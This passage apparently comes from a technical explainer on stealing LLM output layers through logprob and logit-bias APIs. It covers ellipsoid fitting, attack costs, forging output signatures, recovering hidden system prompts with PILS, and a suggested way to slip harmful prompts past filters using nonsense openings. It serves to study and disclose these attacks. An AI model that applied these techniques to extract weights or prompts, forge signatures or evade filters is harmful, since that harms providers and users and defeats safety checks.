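The next layer originally multiplied n(x) by its input weights M. Replacing M with MS leaves the result unchanged, since MS·Sᵀn(x) = Mn(x). Replacing W with WS at the end of the network likewise leaves every logit unchanged for every prompt, since WS·Sᵀn(x) = Wn(x), so no set of queries can show whether the model uses W or WS.

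In real models, RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which complicates the argument slightly because the entries of a rotated vector are mixtures of the original ones. Carlini and colleagues write the scales as a diagonal matrix D and replace M with MDSD⁻¹. The layer then calculates MDSD⁻¹·DSᵀn(x) = MDn(x), the original result. Models also add a small constant, ε, under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The proof still holds because the divisor still depends only on the vector's length.

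LayerNorm adds one condition. It subtracts the average entry, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that this makes that direction different from all others, so S must preserve or reverse it. The condition removes only h − 1 of the rotation's h(h − 1)/2 free numbers, or 4,095 of 8.4 million for h = 4,096. Even this gain depends on knowing how the provider wrote the model. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows how to convert a LayerNorm network to an equivalent RMSNorm network by moving the subtraction into neighbouring matrices, after which any rotation is possible.

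Engineers already use this freedom to rotate a model's hidden vectors. SliceGPT does so to compress models, then deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices. QuaRot (2024) does so before storing the weights in 4 bits. Two companies could therefore serve the same model with different output matrices, and their customers couldn't tell.

### How the sphere becomes an ellipsoid

RMSNorm gives every hidden vector the same length, apart from the learned scales, so the vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying a sphere by a matrix stretches it into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. An attacker with enough logits can measure the ellipsoid's shape, which depends on W.

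The two toy models from the section on open models show what this adds. The rows for tokens A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the second. (The logits of A and B determine those of the other two tokens.) Those models could produce identical logits because their hidden vectors could have any length. Now suppose that both normalise their hidden vectors to length 5:

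| Hidden vector | Logits of A and B, first model | Logits of A and B, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 7, 4 |
| 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 5, 5 |
| −3, 4 | −3, 4 | 1, 4 |

If a is A's logit and b is B's, the points from the first model all lie on the circle a² + b² = 25. The points from the second lie on a tilted ellipse, a² − 2ab + 2b² = 25. An attacker who sees only the logits can find this equation, because an ellipse centred on the origin has the form

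pa² + qab + rb² = 1

and each output gives one linear equation in the unknowns p, q and r. For the second model, the first three outputs give p = 1/25, q = −2/25 and r = 2/25. The fourth output confirms the result.

The attacker then writes the left-hand side as yᵀEy, where y contains the two logits and E is the symmetric matrix with rows (1/25, −1/25) and (−1/25, 2/25). Let W′ be the part of W that belongs to A and B. Since y = W′x and x has length 5, yᵀ(W′W′ᵀ)⁻¹y = 25 for every output. E is therefore (W′W′ᵀ)⁻¹/25, and inverting it gives

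W′W′ᵀ = E⁻¹/25, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1)

The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the two rows, so A's row has length 1.41 and B's has length 1. The off-diagonal entry is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the rows, so the angle is 45 degrees. All three values are correct, whereas the SVD alone gave an angle of about 53 degrees.

To get a set of rows, the attacker uses the Cholesky decomposition, a standard routine that splits such a matrix into a triangular matrix and its transpose. It gives (1.41, 0) for A and (0.71, 0.71) for B. These are the true rows, (1, 1) and (0, 1), turned clockwise by 45 degrees. The attacker can't detect the turn, because turning the hidden vectors by the same amount gives the same logits.

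### The steps for a real model

If the normalisation layer has a learned offset, the centre of the ellipsoid is no longer at the origin, and its h coordinates are unknown too. Together with the h(h + 1)/2 different entries of the symmetric matrix E, this makes h(h + 3)/2 unknowns, or five when h is two. Carlini and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Collect one more output than there are unknowns.
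2. Subtract the first output from all the others, so that the ellipsoid passes through the origin.
3. Use the SVD to find h and the output subspace, and write each output as h coordinates y within it.
4. Find the ellipsoid. Its equation, (y − c)ᵀE(y − c) = 1, contains the unknown centre c. Because the surface passes through the origin, cᵀEc = 1, and the equation simplifies to yᵀEy = 2cᵀEy. This is linear in the entries of E and of the vector Ec.
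5. Calculate c from E and Ec, and scale E so that cᵀEc is 1.
6. Use the Cholesky decomposition to find a matrix M with MᵀM = E.

M turns the ellipsoid back into a sphere of radius one. If U is the matrix of h perpendicular directions from the SVD, then MUᵀW turns the original sphere into a sphere too, so it must be a rotation O. It follows that

W = UM⁻¹O

and UM⁻¹ is the recovered matrix.

With LayerNorm, the sphere has one dimension fewer, because the hidden vectors have an average of zero. If h were three, they would lie on a circle. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson and colleagues handle this by fitting the ellipsoid in h − 1 dimensions and adding the offset back afterwards. (That paper treats the ellipsoid as a way to identify which model produced an output.)

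Carlini and colleagues fold the learned scales D into W, so the attacker recovers WD instead of W. The attacker can't separate the two because doubling one scale and halving the matching column of W leaves WD unchanged. They also centre the logits, which subtracts the average row from every row. The recovered lengths and angles are therefore those of the rescaled and centred rows, and may differ from those in the provider's file.

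They also assume that the arithmetic is precise enough to keep the hidden vectors on a sphere, and that the vectors don't all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The second condition is too weak. In the example, the hidden vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) span the plane, but infinitely many ellipses pass through the two outputs they produce. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, states that the attack instead needs outputs varied enough that only one ellipsoid fits them.

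The last assumption is that ε is negligible. Because of ε, normalised vectors are slightly too short, by different amounts, so the outputs fall just inside the ellipsoid instead of on it. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common value, a vector whose squared entries average 1 before normalisation ends up 0.0005% too short. If they average 0.001, it ends up 0.5% too short.

### Tests on small models

Carlini and colleagues tried the method on Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters. They report that it worked despite the simplifying assumptions. They provide the code, but the paper gives no error figure.

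Finlayson and colleagues tested the approach on a language model with one million parameters, a hidden size of 64 and LayerNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵. They found that the original fitting method sometimes failed on small models. That method looks for the best-fitting quadric, which can be an ellipsoid or an open surface such as a hyperboloid. In two dimensions, a² + b² = 1 is an ellipse, but changing one sign gives a² − b² = 1, a hyperbola. If the ellipsoid is very long in one direction, the corresponding coefficient is close to zero, and the small errors caused by ε can make it negative. E is then no longer positive definite, meaning that yᵀEy is zero or negative for some nonzero y, and the Cholesky decomposition does not exist.

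*A Bayesian Approach Toward Robust Multidimensional Ellipsoid-Specific Fitting* (2024) notes that even two methods designed to fit ellipsoids in many dimensions can return other surfaces. The method it proposes instead was tested in at most 12 dimensions.

Finlayson and colleagues switched to a method that Ying, Yang and Zha published in 2012. It uses semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that can restrict the search to matrices with no negative directions, so the result is always an ellipsoid. They first checked it on a model with random weights and no ε, where the errors were below 10⁻¹⁵. On the trained model, the recovered stretching factors, offset and directions closely matched the true values in plots. The stretching factors were consistently a little too small, as expected if ε keeps the outputs inside the ellipsoid. Using more outputs improved the fit by less and less,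 because the error from ε remained.

This error should matter less in large models. Finlayson and colleagues compared the lengths of normalised vectors in the small model and in a Llama 3 model with a hidden size of 4,096. The lengths were close to the ideal in both models, but closer in Llama.

Khilar measured the remaining ambiguity on an artificial model with h = 64. Aligning the recovered matrix with the true one by a rotation and a change of overall scale left an error of 6·10⁻¹⁶. Allowing any 64-by-64 matrix did no better, so the two matrices differed only by a rotation and scale. When Khilar added random noise to the logits, the attack still found the right hidden size at every noise level, but the error in the matrix grew in proportion to the noise and was about 3% as large. Finding the hidden size only requires a visible drop in the singular values, whereas every error in the logits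 affects the fitted ellipsoid.

### Looking at the layer below

An attacker who knows W up to a rotation can also work out the normalised hidden vector behind each output, up to the same rotation. This raises the question of whether they could then recover the layer below.

Khilar built an example in which the outputs do not determine the network's weights. It places a neural network with 32 neurons under the output layer and feeds it vectors that occupy only 8 of the 64 dimensions. The network's first matrix has 2,048 entries, but 1,792 of its degrees of freedom affect only directions in which the inputs have no component, so changing them leaves every output the same. Adding two neurons that cancel each other also leaves the outputs unchanged, so even the number of neurons cannot be determined from them.

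The figure of 1,792 follows from the choice of 8 input dimensions. Real hidden vectors usually vary in nearly all directions, so the example doesn't show how much of a production model's next layer would stay hidden. Carlini and colleagues give a more general reason for stopping at one layer. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below, which are nonlinear.

### The cost for a production model

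The attack needs about h²/2 outputs, compared with slightly more than h for the ordinary attack. Once the attacker knows the output subspace, each further output requires the logits of only about h tokens. The reference-token method provides K − 1 of these per query, so the total is about

h³/(2(K − 1)) queries

Finlayson and colleagues add a factor of log h because the attacker runs out of single-token prompts and must use longer ones when the number of outputs exceeds the vocabulary size.

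The attacker then has to solve about h²/2 equations in as many unknowns. Solving N equations by standard methods takes on the order of N³ steps, which gives h⁶ here. This table shows the budget for K = 5, and the memory needed to store all the equations as 64-bit numbers:

| Hidden size | Outputs | Queries | Steps (h⁶) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,144 | 34,000 | 7·10¹⁰ | 37 megabytes |
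| 1,024 (ada) | 526,000 | 135 million | 1·10¹⁸ | 2.2 terabytes |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 8.6 billion | 5·10²¹ | 560 terabytes |
| 8,192 | 33.6 million | 69 billion | 3·10²³ | 9,000 terabytes |

For h = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the attack takes 8.6 billion queries, 84 times as many as recovering the layer up to an invertible matrix. At 500 queries per second, this would take more than six months. If the API returned only the chosen token, the best known method would need about 127 billion queries.

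Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the outputs would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, assuming GPT-3.5 Turbo has a hidden size of 4,650. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, the outputs would cost about $16.5 million at GPT-4 Turbo's prices.

These estimates are probably too high for an attacker who forces the model to repeat a token. Carlini's group paid $12 for babbage's output layer, or about 12 cents per million logits. At that rate, the 1.8 billion logits for babbage-002 would cost about $210. The attacker would get this saving only if the outputs from the repeated contexts varied enough to determine the ellipsoid.

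Finlayson and colleagues timed ellipsoid fits in 8 to 256 dimensions on 64 CPUs and extrapolated to larger models. They estimated that the computation would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, but warned that the extrapolation is very rough. Going from 256 dimensions to 8,192 multiplies the number of steps by about a billion.

The computing time is a weaker barrier than this suggests, because it depends on the attacker's hardware. The fastest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so one running at full speed could carry out 5·10²¹ steps in under an hour and a half, and 3·10²³ in about three and a half days. Methods that guarantee an ellipsoid would take longer, since they have to solve a similar problem repeatedly. But a government or a large company could run the calculation for h = 4,096. It would have more trouble sending billions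 of queries to a competitor without being noticed. For a model as small as ada, a well-funded group could have managed both the queries and the calculation in early 2024.

### Faster ways to fit the ellipsoid

Finlayson and colleagues tried to speed up the fitting, but graphics processors did not have enough memory for large models, and approximate methods gave badly wrong parameters. They mention that faster matrix multiplication algorithms, such as Strassen's, could reduce the exponent from 6 to about 5.6 if the method doesn't have to guarantee that the result is an ellipsoid. For h = 4,096, this would in theory cut the computation by a factor of about 25.

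They also argue that no such improvement could get below h⁴ steps, because the system of equations contains on the order of h⁴ numbers. But this limit applies only to methods that write out the whole system. Each equation comes from a single output with h coordinates, so the outputs together contain only about h³/2 numbers. For h = 4,096, the outputs take up 275 gigabytes, while the full system takes up 560 terabytes.

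*A General Algorithm for Solving Rank-one Matrix Sensing* (2023) uses this structure. It looks for a matrix E that gives the right value of yᵀEy for each measured vector y, which is the attacker's problem when the ellipsoid is centred on the origin. It starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly instead of solving all the equations at once. For h = 4,096, each round would take about 1.4·10¹⁴ steps. The main difficulty is the number of rounds, which grows as the permitted error shrinks. With an error of 0.001, the paper's formula gives roughly 3 million rounds, or 4·10²⁰ steps in total, about a twelfth of h⁶. With an error of 0.00001, the algorithm would be slower than the direct method. The formula also applies only to vectors at right angles to one another, and the attacker has h²/2 vectors in a space that has room for only h of these. The paper extends the algorithm to other vectors,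 but a matrix that nearly fits the outputs may still be far from the true one.

*Ellipsoids from Tangents* (2026) reduces the number of measurements needed by using tangents to the surface as well as points on it. In h dimensions, each tangent provides h equations instead of the one that a point provides. In tests in 15 to 20 dimensions, the method recovered every parameter to within the permitted error in 92.2% of cases. An attacker can't easily use this method, because an API returns only points. To find a tangent, they would need many outputs very close to one another, but they can change the prompt only by whole tokens.

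An attacker needs at least as many outputs as E has unknowns. With fewer equations, they can always change E slightly without violating any of them, and a small enough change still leaves an ellipsoid. Results about fitting ellipsoids to random points don't reduce the number of outputs needed. *Randomstrasse101* (2025), a collection of open problems, explains that counting equations and unknowns allows an ellipsoid through at most about h²/2 random points in h dimensions. According to *Universality and sharp thresholds for ellipsoid fitting* (2026), experiments suggest that the real limit is about h²/4, because most of the surfaces that fit more points aren't ellipsoids. That limit is on whether any ellipsoid fits the points, but the attacker's points already lie on one, and the difficulty is that other ellipsoids fit them too.

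### Could quantised weights reveal the rotation?

The proof that nobody can recover W exactly assumes that its entries can be any numbers. If a company stores them in 4 or 8 bits, each entry can take only 16 or 256 values, up to a scaling factor. Most rotations would move the entries to values between the permitted ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker could, in principle, find the right matrix by looking for the one with only permitted values.

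Suppose the attacker in the two-dimensional example knows that the entries of W are whole numbers. The recovered rows are (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). B's row has length 1, so it must be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Each of these allows two whole-number rows for A with the right length and angle. That leaves eight candidates, which differ only in the order and signs of the columns. Such variants would usually all have properly rounded entries, although Carlini and colleagues write that only one matrix would. This ambiguity would be harmless, since it only relabels the hidden coordinates.

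With thousands of dimensions, the attacker can't list the candidates. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Some public-key cryptography relies on similar problems. Carlini and colleagues point out that particular cases may still be easy, but they leave the idea for future work.

There are also practical obstacles. Finlayson and colleagues write that companies generally don't quantise the output layer, even when they quantise the rest of the model. If a company did, the attacker would still recover WD with its average row removed, and would have to find the learned scales and the average row before the entries matched the permitted values. The measurements would also have to be more precise. If the entries of W ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, 8-bit storage would space the permitted values about 0.0008 apart. The typical errors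 in the matrices from ada and babbage were 0.0005 and 0.0007, too large to tell reliably which permitted value an entry had.

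## What a recovered output layer can be used for

Nobody can run a model with only its output layer. In the smallest LLaMA, the rest of the model contains about 98% of the parameters. An attacker still has to query the API to get the hidden vector for a new prompt. Carlini and colleagues wrote that learning the layer appeared to have "no immediate practical consequences". In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues also argued that knowing the hidden size would not help a competitor improve its own model.

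Carlini's group was concerned all the same, partly because an extension of the attack might recover more of the model. They had not expected anyone to be able to extract weights from a production model. The hidden size is also a clue to a model's total size. The group suggested two further uses for the layer but did not test them. It might improve other attacks on the same model, and a customer who fine-tunes a model through an API could check whether the provider's method changes the last layer.

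One such attack is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) describes a version that uses only information Carlini's method can steal, though the paper simulates the theft rather than carrying it out.

An attacker can also use the layer to find tokens that the model can never choose at temperature zero. If one token's row in W is the average of two others, its logit is always the average of theirs and can't be higher than both. The same relation holds in WG, so the attacker doesn't need to know G. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that customers could use such tokens to provoke unexpected behaviour, but they also cite a 2022 finding by Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez that these tokens are rare in practice.

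### Training a copy instead

Someone who wants a working copy of a model can train a new model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) considers an attacker who collects a model's written reasoning and trains a smaller model to predict it token by token. The attacker needs only text, not logprobs or a logit bias.

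Logprobs are better than text alone for training a new model. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a full output shows which token is most likely and also contains information about the alternatives, which the new model can learn from. In the earlier example, the text would show only that the model chose "Paris", while the logprobs would also show that "the" was about a seventh as likely and that "banana" was almost impossible.

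A recovered output layer can help with distillation only by making full outputs cheaper to obtain. Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack was a greater threat than distillation. Distillation is clearly the better way to get a working copy, because it produces a usable model and the attack doesn't. The attack instead gives exact facts about the original, which are more useful for identifying a model than for copying it.

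### Testing which model produced an output

Each model's logits lie in its own output subspace, so the subspace can serve as a signature. To test an output, an auditor centres its logprobs and uses least squares to find the closest point in the subspace. If the distance to that point, called the residual, is close to zero, the output fits the model.

In the earlier example with four tokens, every logit vector had the form (a, b, −b, −a). The output (3, 1, −1, −3) has this form. The closest vector of this form to (3, 1, 0, −4) is (3.5, 0.5, −0.5, −3.5), which leaves a residual of length 1, so a different model must have produced (3, 1, 0, −4).

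The auditor doesn't need to know the prompt, and one output is enough if it includes at least h + 2 logprobs. With only h + 1, the h unknown weights could be chosen to fit any output. An accidental match is very unlikely. In Pythia-70M, for example, the subspace has 512 of the 50,304 dimensions, so a random vector would have only about 1% of its squared length inside it.

The test can also tell apart versions of the same model, which are much more alike than different models are. Finlayson and colleagues compared an output from Pythia-70M after 120,000 training steps with the subspaces of several Pythia checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The output fit only the subspace of the checkpoint that had produced it, and left clear residuals even with the checkpoints immediately before and after.

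### What kind of update did the provider make?

A customer can repeat the test over time to check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the possible results as follows:

| Logits for the same prompt | Output subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or an update that left the output matrix alone |
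| Different | Changed in a few dimensions | LoRA update of the output matrix |
| Different | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

A hidden prompt is text the provider adds to every request. Changing it changes the hidden vectors but not W, so the logits move within the same subspace. Retraining only the inner layers has the same effect, so the test can't distinguish the two. Logits can also differ for harmless reasons. For example, OpenAI's API gave varying answers to identical requests in early 2024.

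LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix. If it adds a matrix of rank r to W, each new logit vector is an old one plus a combination of r fixed directions. Finlayson and colleagues propose detecting such an update by factoring the outputs from before and after it, but they leave an efficient algorithm for future work. A simpler test would put both sets of outputs in one matrix and find its rank with the SVD. The rank is at most h + r after a LoRA update to W, whereas two unrelated output matrices would give about 2h. This test would miss the many LoRA updates that only change inner layers.

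The signature could also help enforce licences. If a company sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, the model's subspace reveals which model it is, even if the company adds a hidden prompt. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly. A mismatch therefore doesn't rule out a violation.

### Forging the signature

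A match isn't conclusive either if someone has a reason to fake it, because anyone who has extracted a model's subspace can produce outputs that pass the test. In the four-token example, a forger whose own model gives (3, 1, 0, −4) can publish (3.5, 0.5, −0.5, −3.5) instead. This keeps the tokens in the same order and makes the residual zero.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson et al.) proposes the ellipsoid as a stricter signature. The verifier computes the normalised hidden vector from the logprobs and measures its length. Because normalisation gives every hidden vector nearly the same length, a wrong length means the output came from another model.

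To forge this signature, an attacker would normally fit the ellipsoid first, which is far more expensive than finding the subspace.

A forger who knows the subspace can still get past this protection, because the ellipsoid adds only one condition to the linear test. The hidden vector must have the right length, but it can point in any direction. The forger can therefore choose almost any output in the subspace and scale all its centred logits by the same factor, trying different factors until the length is right. For example, in the toy model from the previous section with the ellipse a² − 2ab + 2b² = 25, a forger who wants A's logit to be twice B's can use the output (7.07, 3.54), which passes.

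In a real model, exactly one positive multiple of each direction lies on the ellipsoid, as long as the point where all logits are equal is inside it. If the verifier accepts lengths within 0.1% of the correct one, about 1,150 guesses cover a tenfold range of multiples. Finlayson and colleagues know of no forgery method that avoids fitting the ellipsoid, but under their definition of forgery the attacker has a function that checks candidates, so guessing seems to succeed. A verifier could prevent this by limiting attempts or by giving a single verdict on a long series of outputs.

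Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the ellipsoid paper had shown only that the model's parameters are hard to forge. They said it was an open question whether individual outputs can be forged. The difficulty of fitting the ellipsoid also grows only polynomially with h, far more slowly than cryptographers require.

### Comparing four open models

Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipsoid signature on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss, four open models whose output layers they could read directly. Most of these models have different vocabularies, so they first found the tokens that all four share. They then moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, keeping the probabilities of the shared tokens as close as possible to the originals. The converted outputs would therefore have passed the linear test.

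The ellipsoids still identified the right model every time. Each model's outputs were closer to its own ellipsoid than any other model's outputs were, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

The experiment shows that different models are very unlikely to match by accident, even when their linear signatures agree. It is weaker evidence about deliberate forgery, because the conversion preserved the probabilities but wasn't designed to match the lengths.

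### Verifying outputs with a shared secret

Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipsoid to the secret key in a message authentication code. The sender of a message uses a key shared with the receiver to calculate a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that the message is genuine. In their proposal, the provider shares its ellipsoid with a verifier, who checks whether a set of logprobs lies on it. The logprobs serve as both the message and the tag.

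A law could require providers to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check whether the user's logprobs fit the provider's ellipsoid. The check would need neither the prompt nor the rest of the model, so the provider could keep those secret.

Everyone has to trust the third party, because anyone who knows the ellipsoid can also create outputs that lie on it. For the same reason, the provider can't publish the ellipsoid to let users check outputs themselves. Users also need to have saved the logprobs, since the text alone carries no signature. When the paper appeared in 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to logprobs, and only for a few models.

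Because the check authenticates each position separately, a forger could still pass it by collecting many genuine outputs and arranging them so that their most likely tokens spell out a text the model never wrote. To prevent this, the provider could give the verifier a database of every output it has produced, but this might be too expensive. Alternatively, the verifier could use the information that logprobs contain about the preceding text to check whether the outputs belong together.

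Other methods avoid some of these problems. A watermark, which subtly changes how a model chooses words, can remain detectable in the text itself, but the provider has to add it in advance and the verifier needs a long passage. A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer gives a much stronger guarantee, but running the model then takes far more computation. The ellipsoid has the advantage of already being present in virtually every current model.

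### Reconstructing hidden prompts

Attackers can also use the information that logprobs contain about the preceding text. Companies often put confidential instructions before a user's message, and *Language Model Inversion* tried to guess such hidden text from one full output. The compact outputs described earlier let Nazir and colleagues use many consecutive outputs instead.

In prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), the target model answers a hidden prompt, and the attacker records the compressed logprobs at each position of the answer. A second model, trained on such sequences, then guesses the prompt. Later positions help because some words in the prompt affect the answer only after several tokens. In one example, the word "afraid" became recoverable when the target wrote "fear".

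The researchers trained PILS on answers to a collection of 2 million instructions. They tested it on unseen prompts from the same collection, on coding tasks and on requests from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. This table shows the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly:

| Target model and prompts | PILS | Best earlier trained method | Best direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
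| Llama 2 Chat, same collection | 51.1 | 23.4 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat, coding tasks | 60.5 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Anthropic requests | 13.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Llama 2, same collection | 51.2 | 41.0 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2, coding tasks | 48.1 | 10.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama 2, Anthropic requests | 35.4 | 6.3 | 64.5 |

The last column shows the results of asking the target to reveal its prompt, using whichever wording worked best. This never recovered a prompt exactly from the chat model, but it beat PILS in two of the three tests on the base model, which has no chat training. Base models tend to repeat their prompts word for word. PILS also did worse on Llama 3 Instruct, a newer chat model, where it recovered 32.6% of prompts from the same collection and 5.1% of the Anthropic requests.

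System messages, the hidden instructions that companies are most likely to want to protect, were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues scored the overlap between the tokens in the guess and those in the real message on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores were 38 and 34 on two collections of system messages, compared with 89 for prompts from the training collection. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. These guesses might reveal the subject of a message but usually not its wording.

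Collecting the training data is a larger obstacle for an attacker who targets a commercial model. Two million answers of 16 tokens each give 32 million outputs. With a hidden size of 4,096 and an API that returns five logprobs, collecting them by the reference-token method would take about 33 billion queries, almost four times as many as fitting the ellipsoid for a model of that width. Nazir and colleagues did not need these queries because they could run the target models themselves.

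An attacker could instead train PILS on an open model and use it on a closed one, but this worked poorly. When trained on Llama 2 and applied to Mistral 7B Instruct, PILS had an overlap score of 38 on the training collection, compared with 61 for an earlier method that uses only the text of the answers.

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues argued that cheaper full outputs were unlikely to do much harm because prompt inversion was already a known threat. Later results on PILS, which Finlayson co-authored, suggest that this argument underestimated the risk. PILS more than tripled the success rate of prompt inversion on coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat, but an attacker can use it without recovering W.

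### Low rank beyond the last layer

The output subspace limits only a model's next-token predictions. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) asked whether longer stretches of text show a similar pattern.

The extended logit matrix has a row for each opening of a text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the centred logit that the model gives the next token after the opening and the continuation. For example, the entry in the row for "The capital of France" and the column for the continuation "is" and the next token "Paris" is the centred logit of "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

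With only one continuation, the output layer limits the rank of this matrix to h. But each additional continuation could add another h independent directions. With a hidden size of 2,048 and 10,000 openings, the matrix could have full rank with just five continuations. If a matrix with thousands of continuations has low rank, the cause must therefore be something other than the output layer.

Golowich and colleagues tested small OLMo, Llama and Gemma models, as well as Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They used up to 10,000 openings and as many continuations, and usually kept the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. Instead of dropping suddenly, as they do at the hidden size, the singular values declined gradually. The i-th value was roughly proportional to

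1/i^α

with α slightly above 0.5 for most of the matrices. If α is above 0.5, a matrix of fixed rank can approximate the extended matrix to a given accuracy, however large it becomes. If α is below 0.5, the required rank grows with the size of the matrix.

For OLMo-7B, α was 0.536, so close to the threshold that, by the formula, halving the squared error would take a rank about 15,000 times as high. The researchers found more convincing evidence by measuring how much the approximation changed the predicted probabilities. This error fell steadily as they raised the rank from 5 to 500, and the pattern was almost the same in matrices with as few as a sixteenth as many entries.

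They found no such structure in an untrained copy of OLMo-1B, where α was about 0.374, but it appeared early in training. The model must therefore learn the pattern in the extended matrix, unlike the output subspace, which exists before training because the shape of W guarantees it.

### Generating an answer from unrelated prompts

If the extended matrix has approximately low rank, the row for one opening is roughly a weighted sum of the rows for others. Golowich and colleagues used this to continue a target prompt while querying the model only on other openings. At each step, they appended the text generated so far to each of these other openings, collected the logits, took their weighted sum and sampled the next token from the result.

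They tried this with OLMo-1B on 50 fragments of Wikipedia articles and generated five 15-token continuations of each. In the first test, the other openings were also Wikipedia fragments. In the second, they shuffled all the tokens among the openings, which turned them into nonsense. The predictions were further from the model's real ones in the second test, but still closer than those of any comparison method, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The continuations generally contained information from the target prompt.

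Golowich and colleagues suggest that attackers could use the method to get around filters that block harmful prompts, since the filter would receive only nonsense. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because they calculated the weights by querying the model on the target prompt itself, followed by various continuations. They expect an attacker could get the weights from a different, perhaps weaker, model, but did not test this. The method also requires a query for every opening in the set to produce each new token.

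This approach imitates a model's behaviour without recovering any of its weights. The attack on the output layer recovers part of the network almost exactly. The extended matrix gives an approximation with no natural cutoff, so it doesn't reveal a number comparable to the hidden size.

In theory, though, the extended matrix could lead to a copy of the whole model. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model whose extended matrix has rank d is equivalent to a simple network with a memory of d numbers. The network multiplies its memory by one matrix to get the next token's logits. After choosing the token, it updates the memory by multiplying it by another matrix, which depends on the token and its position. They also prove that an attacker who can read logits could learn an approximate copy with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the length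 of the text and the required accuracy.

The proof requires the rank to be exactly d, but real models are only approximately low rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) removes this restriction by giving a learning guarantee for an attacker who can read only approximate logits from a model whose extended matrices are close to low rank on average.

The theorems don't yet make it practical to copy a commercial model this way. With a rank of 500 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the simple network would need a 500-by-500 matrix for every token, or 25 billion numbers for each position in the text. A polynomial number of queries can also be far more than any customer could send.

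## API settings that block the attack or raise its cost

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before Carlini's group published its attack, although nobody had found much practical use for a stolen output layer. The changes made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. They also removed a feature some customers relied on.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI's 2023 ban on combining echo with logprobs did little to stop the attack, because Carlini's group could force the model to repeat a token instead.

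After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The researchers write in their blog post that both companies chose the simplest remedy, limiting queries that combine logprobs and logit bias. The post gives no further detail about Google's change.

Developers quickly noticed OpenAI's change. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a bias still influenced the model's choice of token but no longer changed the returned logprobs. This user had been setting biases of 100 to fill the list of most likely tokens with only the tokens of interest. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user wrote that since March 4 the list had included banned tokens, and that it could now hold 20 tokens instead of 5.

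The earlier example with K = 3 illustrates the difference. The attacker again adds a bias of 10 to "located" and "banana":

| | API applies the bias before calculating logprobs | API calculates logprobs without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Token chosen at temperature zero | located | located |
| First logprob returned | located, −0.010 | Paris, −0.185 |
| Second logprob returned | banana, −5.010 | the, −2.185 |
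| Third logprob returned | Paris, −6.010 | a, −3.185 |

The attacker could work out both gaps exactly under the old design. The new one returns the same three logprobs whatever the bias, so the attacker learns only that the logit of "located" is at most 10 below that of "Paris", because "located" was chosen.

This also explains why OpenAI could safely offer more logprobs. With the old design, 20 logprobs would have revealed 19 logits per query, cutting the number of queries needed to recover the output layer of a model with h = 4,096 and v = 100,000 from 102 million to 22 million. With the new design, the extra logprobs always belong to the most likely tokens, and an attacker would need more than h logprobs per prompt.

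The change was still in place a year later, in April 2025, when a user wrote in *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?* that the API calculated logprobs before applying any bias.

### What customers could see in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's reference page for its chat API, *Create chat completion*, still listed both settings in November 2026. The API allowed biases from −100 to 100 and up to 20 logprobs for each generated token. In August 2026, OpenAI limited its older text-completion API to 5 logprobs, and the documentation for that API still included echo and logit bias.

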